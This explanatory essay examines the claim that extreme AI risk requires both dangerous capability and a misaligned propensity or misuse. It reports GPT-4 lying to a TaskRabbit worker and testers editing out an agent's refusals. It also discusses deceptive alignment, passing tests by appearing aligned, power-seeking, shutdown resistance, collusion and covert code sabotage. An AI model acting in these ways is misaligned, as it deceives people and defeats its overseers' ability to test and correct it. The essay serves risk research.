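# Dangerous capability and misaligned propensity as joint conditions for extreme AI risk

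## Capability and intent before 2023

Research on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) usually distinguishes what a system can do from what it is inclined to do. Serious harm seems to require both the ability to cause it and a disposition, in the system or in someone using it, to use that ability. Toby Shevlane and twenty co-authors made this an explicit claim about extreme risk in May 2023, but military analysts had a version of the idea in the 1950s, and writers on AI worked out another around 2010.

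Suppose someone asks two language models how to make a chemical weapon. The first could give correct instructions but refuses. The second complies but gives instructions that are wrong at nearly every step. The user ends up without a weapon either way. But a prompt that got around the refusal would make the first model dangerous, while the second would have to get better at chemistry first.

The models differ in *capability*, which means what a model can do when it has good prompts and suitable tools and is trying. They also differ in *propensity*, which means how strongly a model tends to act in a certain way in a given range of situations, regardless of what else it could do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) make nearly the same distinction in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*. On their account, a model with a capability would usually succeed if it tried,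 and its propensities are its behavioural tendencies. "Trying" is an awkward word for a program, but it need only mean that the output is directed at the task, though philosophers have since asked whether even that makes propensity part of the definition of capability.

An *evaluation* is a structured test of a model. A capability evaluation tests whether the model can do something, and a propensity evaluation tests what it tends to do when it has a choice. A model can fail a capability test just because it lacks a good prompt or a web browser, so testers put a lot of work into *elicitation*, or getting the model's best possible performance. They rewrite prompts, add tools, or fine-tune the model by training it further on examples of the task.

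The weapon case is an example of *misuse*, in which a model helps a person cause harm that the person intends. *Misalignment* is a model's tendency to act against what its developer or user intends. For example, a model assigned to maintain servers might copy itself to an outside machine when nobody wanted it to. A propensity to refuse can stop misuse, and a propensity to gather resources without being asked would itself be a form of misalignment.

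GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was less clear-cut than either model in the imaginary pair. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares an early version, trained to follow instructions, with the launch version, which had more training to be helpful and harmless. The early version answered a prompt about making a dangerous chemical at home and a request for a way to launder money undetected. The launch version declined both. The extra training probably changed what the model did with such requests far more than it changed what the model knew. But GPT-4 also resembled the ignorant model in some ways. Experts whom OpenAI recruited to probe it before release found that its answers about weapons were often wrong or too vague to use, and that longer answers contained more errors. They could not get it to engineer new biochemical substances, but it did save time on research, in some cases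 several hours. A model can therefore be capable enough to help a little with a dangerous task without being capable enough to complete it.

### Singer's formula

Defence analysts have a saying that threat equals capability times intent. Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traced it to a 1958 article on disarmament by J. David Singer, an American political scientist, who wrote it as a formula for how one state perceives another:

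$$\text{Threat-Perception} = \text{Estimated Capability} \times \text{Estimated Intent}$$

Because the formula multiplies capability by intent, the product is zero if either factor is zero, so a state can stop looking threatening by giving up its weapons or by convincing its rivals that it means no harm. If the factors were added instead, an unarmed enemy would still count as a threat. Multiplication also makes the importance of each factor depend on the size of the other. If capability grows tenfold, intent has to fall to a tenth of its former level to keep the threat the same. Applied to AI, this means that a small propensity for harm that hardly matters in a weak model could matter a great deal in a strong one.

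The arithmetic is only a rough guide, since neither factor has a natural unit and both are estimates. A state with a well-hidden arsenal gets an estimated capability of zero but is still dangerous, much as a model may fail a test because the testers never found the right prompt. Intent is harder to estimate than capability, because analysts can count tanks and aircraft but have to infer intentions from signals, psychology and past conduct. For states, the two factors are also not independent, since a country that buys arms, even for defence, gives its neighbours a reason to think worse of its intentions.

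### Why intelligence and goals might come apart

It is unclear whether AI researchers took the pairing from military analysis. Its more obvious root in their field is philosophical. In 2012 Nick Bostrom gave the name *orthogonality thesis* to the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. ("Almost" allows for exceptions, such as a system too simple to hold a complicated goal.) A brilliant machine might want only to make paperclips, and its intelligence would not lead it to want something better. Bostrom was arguing against the idea that a sufficiently intelligent machine would be wise, and therefore kind.

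The thesis underlies *separability*, the assumption that capability and propensity can be defined, measured and reasoned about independently. But it isn't enough to justify that assumption, because it only concerns which agents are possible. It doesn't establish which agents training tends to produce, or whether a tester can measure one property without knowing the other. Capability and propensity could still correlate, as height and weight do in adults, even though almost any combination is possible.

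*Instrumental convergence*, by contrast, is the claim that many different final goals give an agent the same intermediate reasons to stay in operation, acquire resources and keep others from interfering. The intuition is that a system that stops running too early, or never gets the minimum resources it needs, will fail at its goal even if the goal has nothing to do with survival. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made a similar argument in 2008, and Bostrom developed the point alongside the orthogonality thesis. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* accepted the claim, describing power-seeking as the best policy for most reward functions (the scores that systems learn to maximise).

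If this is right, a system's disposition is partly predictable from its capability, because a better planner is better at finding these reasons and acting on them. In Singer's terms, intent stops being a separate number and becomes a function of capability. Write the threat as $T = C \cdot I(C)$. Its rate of growth as capability rises is then

$$\frac{dT}{dC} = I(C) + C \cdot I'(C).$$

The first term is the familiar one, in which capability grows while intent stays the same. The second term is the growth in intent itself, which is assumed to be zero when the two factors are treated as independent.

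The argument does not establish how large that second term is for actual models, which is an empirical question. Instrumental convergence describes the best plans for reaching a goal, and a model that has no stable goal or cannot plan coherently need not follow them. OpenAI cited evidence that existing models could identify power-seeking as a useful strategy, but that is a capability. A model that can explain why an agent would want power may have no tendency to seek it.

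### The first practical tests

OpenAI gave early access to GPT-4 to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose evaluation team, ARC Evals, later became the independent group METR. The team also tested Anthropic's model Claude. In *Crash Testing GPT-4* (2023), an interview with the magazine *Asterisk*, the team's leader, Barnes, described its danger threshold as whether a model could plausibly replicate itself autonomously if no human resisted. She reasoned that most technologies have self-limiting downsides because a person must decide when to use them, but that this limit is absent for an agent that seeks power without a person in the loop.

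*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) gave the team's fuller account. To count as capable of "autonomous replication and adaptation", a system had to be able to make money, spend it on computing power, install and improve itself on new machines, and notice when a strategy was failing and try another. It did not need to be able to escape its developer's control, because the team wanted a threshold that would still bound the risk if somebody stole or leaked the model.

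A language model only produces text, so the team built agents around it. A program gave the model a goal and a list of possible actions. The model wrote out some reasoning and chose an action, and the program carried it out, added the result to the prompt, and repeated the cycle. The team built three agents on GPT-4 and one on Claude, and gave them twelve tasks, from finding a password in a set of files to stealing a consenting student's university login with a fraudulent email. The researchers chose tasks they thought were easier than surviving outside the lab, so that an agent that failed most of them was very unlikely to be able to replicate.

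The agents solved only the easiest tasks. In the login task, a GPT-4 agent took more than a hundred actions, but early on it researched the wrong person, who had the same name as its target. It then wrote a polished invitation from Harvard University based on that person's interests. Kinniment and colleagues concluded that the agents were far from the threshold. However, they thought that fine-tuning alone might produce much better agents, and that the tests gave no good assurance about the next generation of models.

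In the login run, the agent also refused to continue ten times, in roughly 6 per cent of its actions. A supervisor edited out the refusals, replacing a sentence such as "I cannot complete this task" with "I will make a plan to accomplish this task", and let the model continue. The stated aim was to test the agents' ability, not their inclination. The experimenters set propensity by hand so that they could observe capability separately. This worked well enough on models that would continue after one sentence was edited.

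A famous episode from the GPT-4 tests is decent evidence that the model could produce a convincing lie as a step in a task. Many people also took it as evidence about the model's inclinations, but it provides very little evidence of how often GPT-4 would lie unprompted. The model needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs, so it messaged a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit. The worker asked whether it was a robot. Prompted to reason out loud, the model wrote that it should not reveal this and should make up an excuse, then claimed to have a vision impairment. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that the researchers had supplied the TaskRabbit credentials and explicitly suggested hiring a worker. Barnes explained that a person also did the web browsing on the model's instructions, because the team had no good browsing tool yet.

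ARC Evals tested capability first partly because Barnes did not think alignment was yet good enough to do much to keep models safe. The models' refusals were not much of an obstacle, and even if they had been, she would not have wanted to rely on them, because testers can try only a tiny fraction of the prompts that the public will try. A more capable model might also realise it was being tested and give whatever answers would get it released. The Anthropic researchers Bowman and Schiefer were no more hopeful in *Intelligence Testing*, in the magazine's next issue. When asked how to begin measuring alignment, Schiefer said part of the answer was that no one was really sure.

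Capability tests were not reliable either. Asked how confident he would be that a capability was absent after his team had looked for it and failed to find it, Bowman answered "Not very." But capability tests could also provide some evidence about alignment. Models at the time struggled to carry out five steps in a row, which Schiefer took as evidence, though not proof, that they could not manage a complicated deception. For such weak models, a capability test could stand in for the propensity test that nobody knew how to build. In July 2024, Barnes told Filan in *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* that the case for the safety of current models rested on capability evaluations, and that in future it might rest more on tests of alignment or of the controls around a model.

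### "Alignment evaluation" and "propensity evaluation"

Tests of what a model tends to do have had several names. The fullest history is in *Thinking About Propensity Evaluations* (2024), an unfinished post from a research project on such tests. It traces the term "alignment evaluations" to *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, a paper from December 2021. Shevlane and his co-authors used that term before "propensity evaluations" appeared in October 2023, in an online discussion of companies' safety policies. A month later, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models, was using the term "system propensities".

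The definitions changed less than the names. In July 2023 the researcher Evan Hubinger described an alignment evaluation as a test of the circumstances in which a model would try to do something, such as convincing people not to shut it down. Apollo defined a propensity as a system's tendency to express one behaviour over another. Its example was GPT-4's predecessor GPT-3.5, which usually refused to write harmful content, although users could get it to do so by bypassing its safeguards.

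"Propensity evaluation" is a narrower term than "alignment evaluation", which had covered both a model's actions and its values. *Thinking About Propensity Evaluations* uses it for tests of which actions a model favours, regardless of its motives. Many tests called propensity evaluations also measure capability. For example, a model that knows more will give more correct answers, and so be more truthful, even if its honesty, meaning its tendency to state what it takes to be true, is unchanged. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 on an internal test of avoiding false statements about the world. Either greater knowledge or a greater tendency to admit ignorance could produce that gain.

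## The 2023 claim that extreme risk needs both capability and a disposition to harm

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) proposed that AI developers test their models for both the capability and the propensity to cause extreme harm. Researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, ARC and a number of universities and research centres wrote the paper. Developers already tested for smaller harms such as racial bias, toxic language and false statements. The results of the new tests would help them decide whether to train a model, whether to release it and how well to guard it.

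"Model evaluation for extreme risks" defines extreme harm as harm that is very large even relative to the scale of a model's deployment. This presumably excludes the total damage a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could do through small individual harms. The paper gives rough thresholds of tens of thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic or environmental damage. It also counts severe disruption of the social and political order, such as a war between states, a serious decline in public discourse, or the widespread disempowerment of publics and governments. The definition concerns only outcomes, so a war would count whether or not anyone intended it.

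### The ingredients of extreme risk

Shevlane and colleagues wanted evaluation to establish how capable a model is of causing extreme harm and how much propensity it has to do so. Dangerous capability evaluations address the first question, and the paper lists nine capabilities to test for, including cyber-offence, deception and weapons acquisition. Alignment evaluations address the second.

A diagram in the paper combines capability with the disposition to harm. It has four numbered elements, and a harmful project needs elements 1 and 2 plus either 3 or 4. In *An early warning system for novel AI risks*, a post on Google DeepMind's website, Shevlane (2023) explained that the model does not have to provide every ingredient itself. The model or the user can supply any of them, and either could outsource one to hired workers or to another AI system. The last ingredient, the harmful application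 of these capabilities, comes from the user in cases of misuse, from the model in cases of misalignment, or from a mixture of both.

With $\land$ for "and" and $\lor$ for "or", the diagram becomes

$$\underbrace{c_1 \land c_2 \land (c_3 \lor c_4)}_{\text{capability}} \;\land\; (\text{misuse} \lor \text{misalignment}),$$

or $C \land (U \lor M)$ for short, where $C$ is sufficient capability, $U$ is misuse and $M$ is misalignment.

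Users and outside helpers can supply abilities that a model lacks, so $C$ depends on whatever the model works with as well as on the model itself. GPT-4 got help with a CAPTCHA from a TaskRabbit worker, and a trained chemist could contribute laboratory skills. A tester who examines the model alone may therefore underestimate $C$.

The formula simplifies in two other ways. It allows only yes or no, whereas both of the original questions ask "to what extent", and it leaves out the deployment. An appendix to the paper lists deployment variables that a developer can adjust, such as the number of users, the model's tools, how many actions it can chain together and how closely the provider monitors its outputs. These help determine the model's *affordances*, meaning what the deployment lets it do. A capable, misaligned model with a handful of users and no internet access has fewer ways to do damage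 than the same model on the open web. The paper warns, though, that a sufficiently capable and poorly aligned model might pose extreme risk even in a restricted, small-scale deployment.

It is less clear whether Shevlane and his co-authors meant the formula as a list of sufficient conditions or necessary ones. Shevlane wrote of ingredients "sufficient for extreme risk", which means that the risk is present wherever all the ingredients are. The joint-conditions claim, that extreme risk *needs* both capability and a harmful disposition, is about necessity. Shevlane came close to it when he wrote that the capabilities must be applied for harm, through misuse or failures of alignment. But he and his co-authors considered only risks from misuse and misalignment, so half of the claim, that the harm must involve one or the other, is true by definition.

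The substantive half of the claim is that capability is necessary. The 2023 paper supports this with a good observation in a footnote, that even well-resourced terrorist groups determined to cause extreme harm often fail. Some people already have the intent but have mostly lacked the ability, which a model could supply.

### The model's part in misuse

When a terrorist uses a model to plan an attack, the harmful intent is the terrorist's. The model needs no aim of its own, and one that cheerfully helped everybody with everything would do very well. So the propensity that a tester should care about in this case is whether the model resists. If $W$ stands for a user who wants to cause extreme harm and $R$ for the model's successful resistance, the formula expands to

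$$C \land \big((W \land \lnot R) \lor M\big),$$

where $\lnot$ means "not".

Shevlane and colleagues took five behaviours from earlier research for alignment evaluations to look for. A tester should find out whether a model:

- pursues long-term goals in the real world that neither its developer nor its user gave it;
- seeks power;
- resists attempts to shut it down;
- will collude with other AI systems against human interests if something induces it to;
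- resists malicious users who try to get at its dangerous capabilities.

Resistance to malicious users is the only item on the list that a developer hopes to find. A general test of obedience is not enough, because a model should let its operators switch it off but refuse a user who asks for help making a nerve agent. The tester has to distinguish whom the model resists and over what.

It seems prudent to assume that at least one user of a publicly released model has bad intentions. $W$ is then true, and safety from misuse depends on $R$, which is fragile. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), noted that people can often remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it. Anyone who steals the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, can do this at leisure. That leaves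 $C \land W$, a capable model and a person who wants to misuse it. This helps to explain why the 2023 paper called for unusually strong security, including protection against developers' own staff and the model itself as well as outside attackers.

### Assuming the worst

"Model evaluation for extreme risks" (2023) offers a simple heuristic, which is that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capability profile would be sufficient for extreme harm, "assuming misuse and/or misalignment".

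The assumption makes $(U \lor M)$ true, so the formula reduces to $C$. A developer can therefore classify a model without knowing its propensities. A model that had behaved perfectly in every test would still count as highly dangerous if it had the capabilities, just as smallpox virus does in a well-run laboratory. This approach is sensible when nobody can measure a model's propensities well and thieves or careless updates might change them.

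Propensity matters again when the developer decides what to do with the model. Shevlane and colleagues thought a developer would need two things to deploy a highly dangerous model: very strong controls against misuse, and very strong assurance, through alignment evaluations, that the model will behave as intended. The controls address $U$ and the assurance addresses $M$.

What happens when the capability is missing? The formula is false in exactly these circumstances:

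$$\lnot\big(C \land (U \lor M)\big) \iff \lnot C \,\lor\, (\lnot U \land \lnot M).$$

If the formula is right, a developer can show that extreme risk is absent by showing that the model lacks the dangerous capability. A developer who can't show that has to show both that nobody who might get hold of the model would misuse it and that the model wouldn't behave in a misaligned way in any situation it might encounter.

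Shevlane and colleagues' heuristic is that capable models are highly dangerous. This doesn't imply that incapable models are safe, and they never wrote that it did. That conclusion also requires that the capability be necessary for the harm and that the tests be good enough to establish its absence. Developers later made the inference from missing capability to safety a routine part of their safety arguments. Shah and colleagues, who included three of the 2023 authors, wrote that they would typically use dangerous capability evaluations to argue that a model lacks the capabilities needed for misuse, so misuse is implausible and the model needs no mitigations.

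For misuse, the inference seems reasonable within limits. The footnote about terrorists supports the idea that capability is necessary, and a model that adds nothing to what an attacker can already do doesn't make the attacker more dangerous. The premise that a test can establish that a model lacks a dangerous capability is weaker, and the 2023 paper had already given reasons to doubt it.

### The authors' own cautions

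The paper's clearest example concerned GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. Many months after GPT-3 was created, researchers found that it performed significantly better when the prompt led it to reason step by step. A test in its first months would have missed this improvement. The paper also noted that a model might later use more advanced models as tools, so its effective capabilities would grow after it had passed its tests. Testers also could not expect to anticipate every route to disaster, especially for a highly capable model that might find creative strategies. $\lnot C$ is therefore a claim about a particular date and set of methods, and it can go out of date even if the model doesn't change.

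"Model evaluation for extreme risks" predicts that alignment evaluations will be even harder than capability evaluations. The paper's goal is a process that could conclude with high confidence that even a very capable model is not dangerously misaligned. This is difficult because a model has to behave well across a huge range of situations, and good behaviour in one may be weak evidence about the others. In the paper's example, a model says, when asked, that it does not object to being shut down, which gives no evidence of what it would do if it had a real opportunity to prevent its shutdown.

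If a model gets through $n$ independent trials without a failure, a tester can be 95 per cent confident only that its failure rate is below about $3/n$. Ruling out failure rates above one in ten million with that confidence would take about thirty million trials without a failure. Even then, a model that performed a million tasks a day could fail once every ten days. Most failures would be harmless, but a single one might be enough to cause extreme harm.

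The 2023 paper suggested ways to make better use of a limited number of trials. Testers could use AI systems to write many more test situations. They could concentrate on situations likely to expose bad behaviour, including honeypots, which are staged opportunities to misbehave. Researchers could also study how behaviour in one kind of situation carries over to another, since nobody can ever simulate every situation.

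None of this helps much if a model recognises a test and behaves well only while being tested, a danger that Barnes also raised and the authors called *deceptive alignment*. The $3/n$ calculation assumes that test trials resemble real work, and a deceptively aligned model breaks that assumption however large $n$ is. The authors therefore advised against relying only on behavioural tests. They hoped that researchers would learn to study a model's goals directly in its weights and internal activity, but in 2023 this was still only an ambition.

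Testing could even make the problem worse. If developers train a model to pass an evaluation, its score no longer indicates safety. The paper compared this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars performed well in official tests and badly on the road. A weaker version of the effect appears even when developers are honest. If they discard every training method that produces models that fail, the remaining methods will be those that produce aligned models and those that produce models good at appearing aligned. The paper warned that the field might select for deception over the long run.

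"Model evaluation for extreme risks" also lists overtrust among the limitations of evaluation, meaning that developers might release risky models under a false sense of security. It calls model evaluation "necessary but not sufficient" for dealing with extreme risks, which makes it hard to treat a model's failure on a capability test as a complete argument for safety.

"Model evaluation for extreme risks" (2023) sorts evaluations into two categories, without claiming that capability and propensity are independent or that the division is always clean. For example, it treats *agency*, the degree to which a system pursues goals, as partly a matter of capability (can the model pursue goals effectively?) and partly a matter of alignment (is it more goal-directed than its developer intended?).

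### Harm that nobody intends

Shevlane and colleagues left two kinds of risk out of scope. The first was *structural risk*, which depends especially heavily on how AI interacts with social, political and economic forces. They excluded it because so much of the cause lies outside the model that testing the model reveals less about it. The second was the risk from models that perform important tasks incompetently, for which they thought existing tests of accuracy and robustness were the most relevant. Both reasons are about which tests to build first and have no bearing on whether such harms could be extreme. Shevlane and colleagues did not suggest that the harms would be small.

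The 2023 paper's idea of structural risk comes from *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) by Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, who later co-wrote the 2023 paper. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected to dividing AI risks into misuse and accidents, because this directs attention to the last person or machine in a long chain of causes. Their main historical example was the European railway system before the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, interlocking timetables forced states to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a general war. Historians still argue about how much the railways contributed, but if this interpretation is right, the railways helped cause millions of deaths even though they worked as intended and nobody misused them.

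They described a possible equivalent for AI. Nuclear deterrence depends on each state being able to strike back after an attack. If AI made it much easier to track submarines and mobile missiles, a state might fear losing that ability and feel pressure to strike first in a crisis, even if its motives were defensive. The resulting war could be fought without any AI system. An evaluation of the tracking software would find a model that did its job accurately and did not refuse any request it should have accepted. It would satisfy neither $U$ nor $M$, at least as most people would use the terms, but the outcome would be a war between states, which is one of the 2023 paper's examples of extreme harm.

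Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues developed the objection most fully in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They cited the 2023 paper among work shaped by two scenarios: deliberate misuse and an abrupt grab for power by misaligned systems. They argued that humanity could permanently lose control of its future even if neither happened.

The argument starts from the fact that economies, states and cultures currently depend on people. In the United States, consumers account for around 70 per cent of spending, and around 60 per cent of national income pays for labour. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to keep them productive and reasonably content. It also needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. Voting and consumer choice give people some explicit control over these institutions, but much of their influence is a by-product of being needed.

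If AI systems become better and cheaper than people at almost every job, firms that insist on human oversight of every decision will lose business to firms that don't. Ordinary people would earn less from work, so they would have less to spend and less economic influence. A state that taxes AI profits would no longer depend much on its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compared such a state to oil-rich states, which have less need to respond to the public. The state could redistribute the wealth, but people would then depend on the goodwill of a state that no longer needs them. In the worst case, they would be unable to get even basic necessities.

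Kulveit and colleagues argued that all this could happen while each AI system successfully follows its own local goals, so neither misuse nor misalignment is necessary. Even the capability condition seems to fit poorly, because the damage would come from AI being a cheaper accountant or a faster administrator, and neither ability is on the list of nine dangerous capabilities. The result would still be the widespread disempowerment of publics and governments, which is explicitly part of the 2023 paper's definition of extreme risk.

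The evidence for this scenario is economic reasoning and historical comparison, and no experiment could settle it. Much depends on whether AI replaces people in nearly every role and whether people fail to coordinate against the consequences. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share. If progress stalls, human labour may stay valuable and the mechanism may never start. These doubts affect how likely gradual disempowerment is. But the scenario only has to be possible to show that misuse or misalignment is not strictly necessary, and it is hard to see what would make it impossible.

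A defender of the formula could broaden "misalignment" so that $M$ includes a misaligned economy or state, since Kulveit and colleagues themselves apply "alignment" to institutions as well as to AI systems. The formula would then cover their scenario, but a developer could no longer find out whether $M$ was true by testing a model. The measurements that Kulveit and colleagues proposed describe a society, and include AI's share of national income and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI.

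This gives some support to the 2023 paper's reason for leaving out structural risks. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) takes a similar view of gradual loss of control. It classifies the risk as unintentional and spread across many agents, and places much of the work of managing it downstream of the model, in how society adopts AI and meets people's needs. Testing a model before release is unsuited to most of that work, so a good test result gives little assurance against structural harm.

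### Harm from incompetence

Accidents pose a different problem for the formula, because they can come from too little capability. Shah and colleagues gave the example of an AI agent running a power grid. The agent doesn't know that a transmission line needs maintenance, so it overloads the line and causes a power cut. A better-informed agent would have avoided this. A model that shows no dangerous capabilities in tests might therefore still be dangerous if somebody put it in charge of something important.

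Two years after the 2023 paper, Shah and colleagues kept both exclusions and gave a fuller argument about mistakes. They argue that the threshold for severe harm is very high, and that standard safety engineering already makes a human mistake extremely unlikely to reach it. Many important systems also have defences against deliberate attackers, which should stop mistakes too. This argument is fairly convincing where such defences exist and people continue to maintain them.

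Shah and colleagues thought severe harm from mistakes was most plausible in military use, where competition may lead states to deploy unreliable systems despite extreme stakes, and in scientific research, where an AI system might develop a destructive technology without realising what it was. They mentioned "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of ordinary biological molecules, whose dangers scientists happened to recognise in advance. The research case is harder to reconcile with the joint-conditions claim because the system is highly capable, its user has good intentions, and it is trying to help.

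Whether a system that causes harm counts as misaligned depends on the definition. Shah and colleagues call a system misaligned if it *knowingly* causes harm against its developer's intent. They use "knowing" broadly, to include any cause present in the system or its training, so a lending model with a learned bias against a minority is misaligned. A chatbot that jokes about death without having been told that the user is at a funeral has made a mistake, but is not misaligned. If the definition did not require knowledge, more accidents would fall under $M$ and the formula would have fewer exceptions.

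Human negligence also blurs the line between accident and misuse. In the fatal Uber self-driving car crash of 2018, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe discussed, the car detected the victim in time for its emergency brake to prevent the collision. Engineers had turned the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad next to competitors. Nobody wanted a death, but "accident" seems too generous a word. One commenter on David Krueger's post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* took him to believe that negligent but unintended events might make up most of the existential risk from AI, and placed such events between accident and misuse.

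One might expect accidents to become less of a concern as models improve. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, found some reason to doubt this. They gave models the same task many times, usually at least thirty, and divided the errors into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

A model has high bias if it gives the same wrong answer every time, as one would expect of a system that consistently pursues the wrong goal, and high variance if its wrong answer changes each time. The researchers called the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence" and measured it on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, using Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family.

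Errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Longer attempts at the same question were also more incoherent, despite similar accuracy, so question difficulty alone does not explain the pattern. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions but often less coherent on the hardest ones, though that second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues concluded that future failures might look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

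The measure is a proportion, however, which limits what it can establish about danger. If a model's total error falls from 10 to 2 while the part due to variance falls from 4 to 1.2, its error-incoherence rises from 40 to 60 per cent even though it makes fewer errors of both kinds. The larger models made fewer errors overall. None of the tasks came close to extreme harm, so scattered answers on a science quiz are weak evidence about the risk of a catastrophe in a power station.

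The result is more useful for designing tests. Most of the behaviours that the 2023 paper proposes looking for in alignment evaluations, such as seeking power or resisting shutdown, are what one would expect from a system with a consistent aim. An agent that wipes a database on one run in a thousand and works sensibly on the rest might show none of them. To catch it, a tester would have to run the same task thousands of times and count the bad outcomes, whatever their cause.

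## The nine dangerous capabilities listed in 2023

Shevlane and colleagues listed nine capabilities that could make a model dangerous: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness and self-proliferation. They described the list as non-exhaustive, and they left out generally useful skills such as browsing the internet and understanding text, although most harmful projects would need those too. Improving these general skills can therefore also make a model more dangerous.

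Most of the nine are *offensive* capabilities, which help whoever uses them to exert influence or threaten security. Others would mainly help a misaligned model to evade human oversight. The paper's example is situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and what is happening to it. Shevlane and colleagues did not sort all nine this way, and some belong in both groups. Cyber-offence, for example, includes breaking into networks, which would be useful to a criminal. It also includes slipping subtle bugs into code while working as a coding assistant, which could give a misaligned model a way into its developer's systems later.

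The agents that ARC Evals tested in 2023 were far from being able to survive on their own. By December 2026, models had overtaken human experts on some tests of the listed skills, though the tests match some of those skills much better than others.

### Cyber-offence

The cyber-offence entry covers finding vulnerabilities, writing code to exploit them, making good decisions once inside a network, and evading automated defences and human defenders. A hostile state or criminal group with enough of these skills could shut down hospitals or a power grid.

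The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests for such skills in two ways. In a *capture-the-flag* challenge, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. In a *cyber range*, it has to link many steps into one attack on a simulated network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports results for both from April 2026. Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, succeeded at expert-level capture-the-flag challenges 73 per cent of the time. No model could complete any of these before April 2025.

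The range, called "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control of a company network. AISI estimated that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. A later version of the same model finished it in six of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* But the range had no active defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended networks to which it already had access.

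AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on a harder range from December of that year, which had stronger security and no attack route planted by its designers. A model started on a networked machine without a login and had to recover the scrambled password of the main administrator in the research division. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median run for GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

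The models had to form hypotheses about unfamiliar defences, run experiments and build their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. This is good evidence for most of the cyber-offence entry, but much weaker evidence about evading defenders, because the network had automated protection but no security team to respond. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' own security features, and a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up, but did not take it as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. The range is already nearly useless for comparing the best models, since both succeed every time.

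### Persuasion and deception

In the 2023 list, persuasion and manipulation is the ability to shape people's beliefs, even by convincing them of falsehoods, to promote a narrative, and to get people to do things they otherwise wouldn't, including unethical acts. Used at scale, this ability could damage public debate. A misaligned model could also use it on the people who are supposed to check its work.

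*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics. The strongest human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They had chosen the topics, were paid for time to prepare and could win up to £1,000. The debaters shifted opinion by 8.3 percentage points relative to the comparison group, and the AI systems shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

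The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much they write. They averaged 294 words per message, against the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human message lengths and writing speeds in the second experiment, the systems made about 12 claims per conversation and did no better than debaters who had practised against them. The number of claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did.

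When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In a separate experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a professional fundraiser. Claude raised donations by 21 pence per person and the fundraisers by 7, so AI's advantage extends to at least one kind of action. But donating part of a pound to a well-known charity is very different from the unethical acts in the 2023 entry. The participants had also agreed to talk to a stranger, for a median of about ten minutes, which most targets of propaganda would not do.

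The deception entry covers a narrower set of skills: making up believable falsehoods, predicting how a lie will affect someone, keeping track of what to withhold, and passing for a human. These skills would be useful for fraud and for hiding a model's aims from its developer.

Hackenburg and colleagues also found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that the persuader had "lied or made things up". Participants felt that they learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. This suggests that a model could easily deceive people, at least in a short conversation about policy. The experiment did not measure how well a model deceives, because an inaccurate claim can be an honest mistake, and nobody asked a model to hide something and keep its story consistent.

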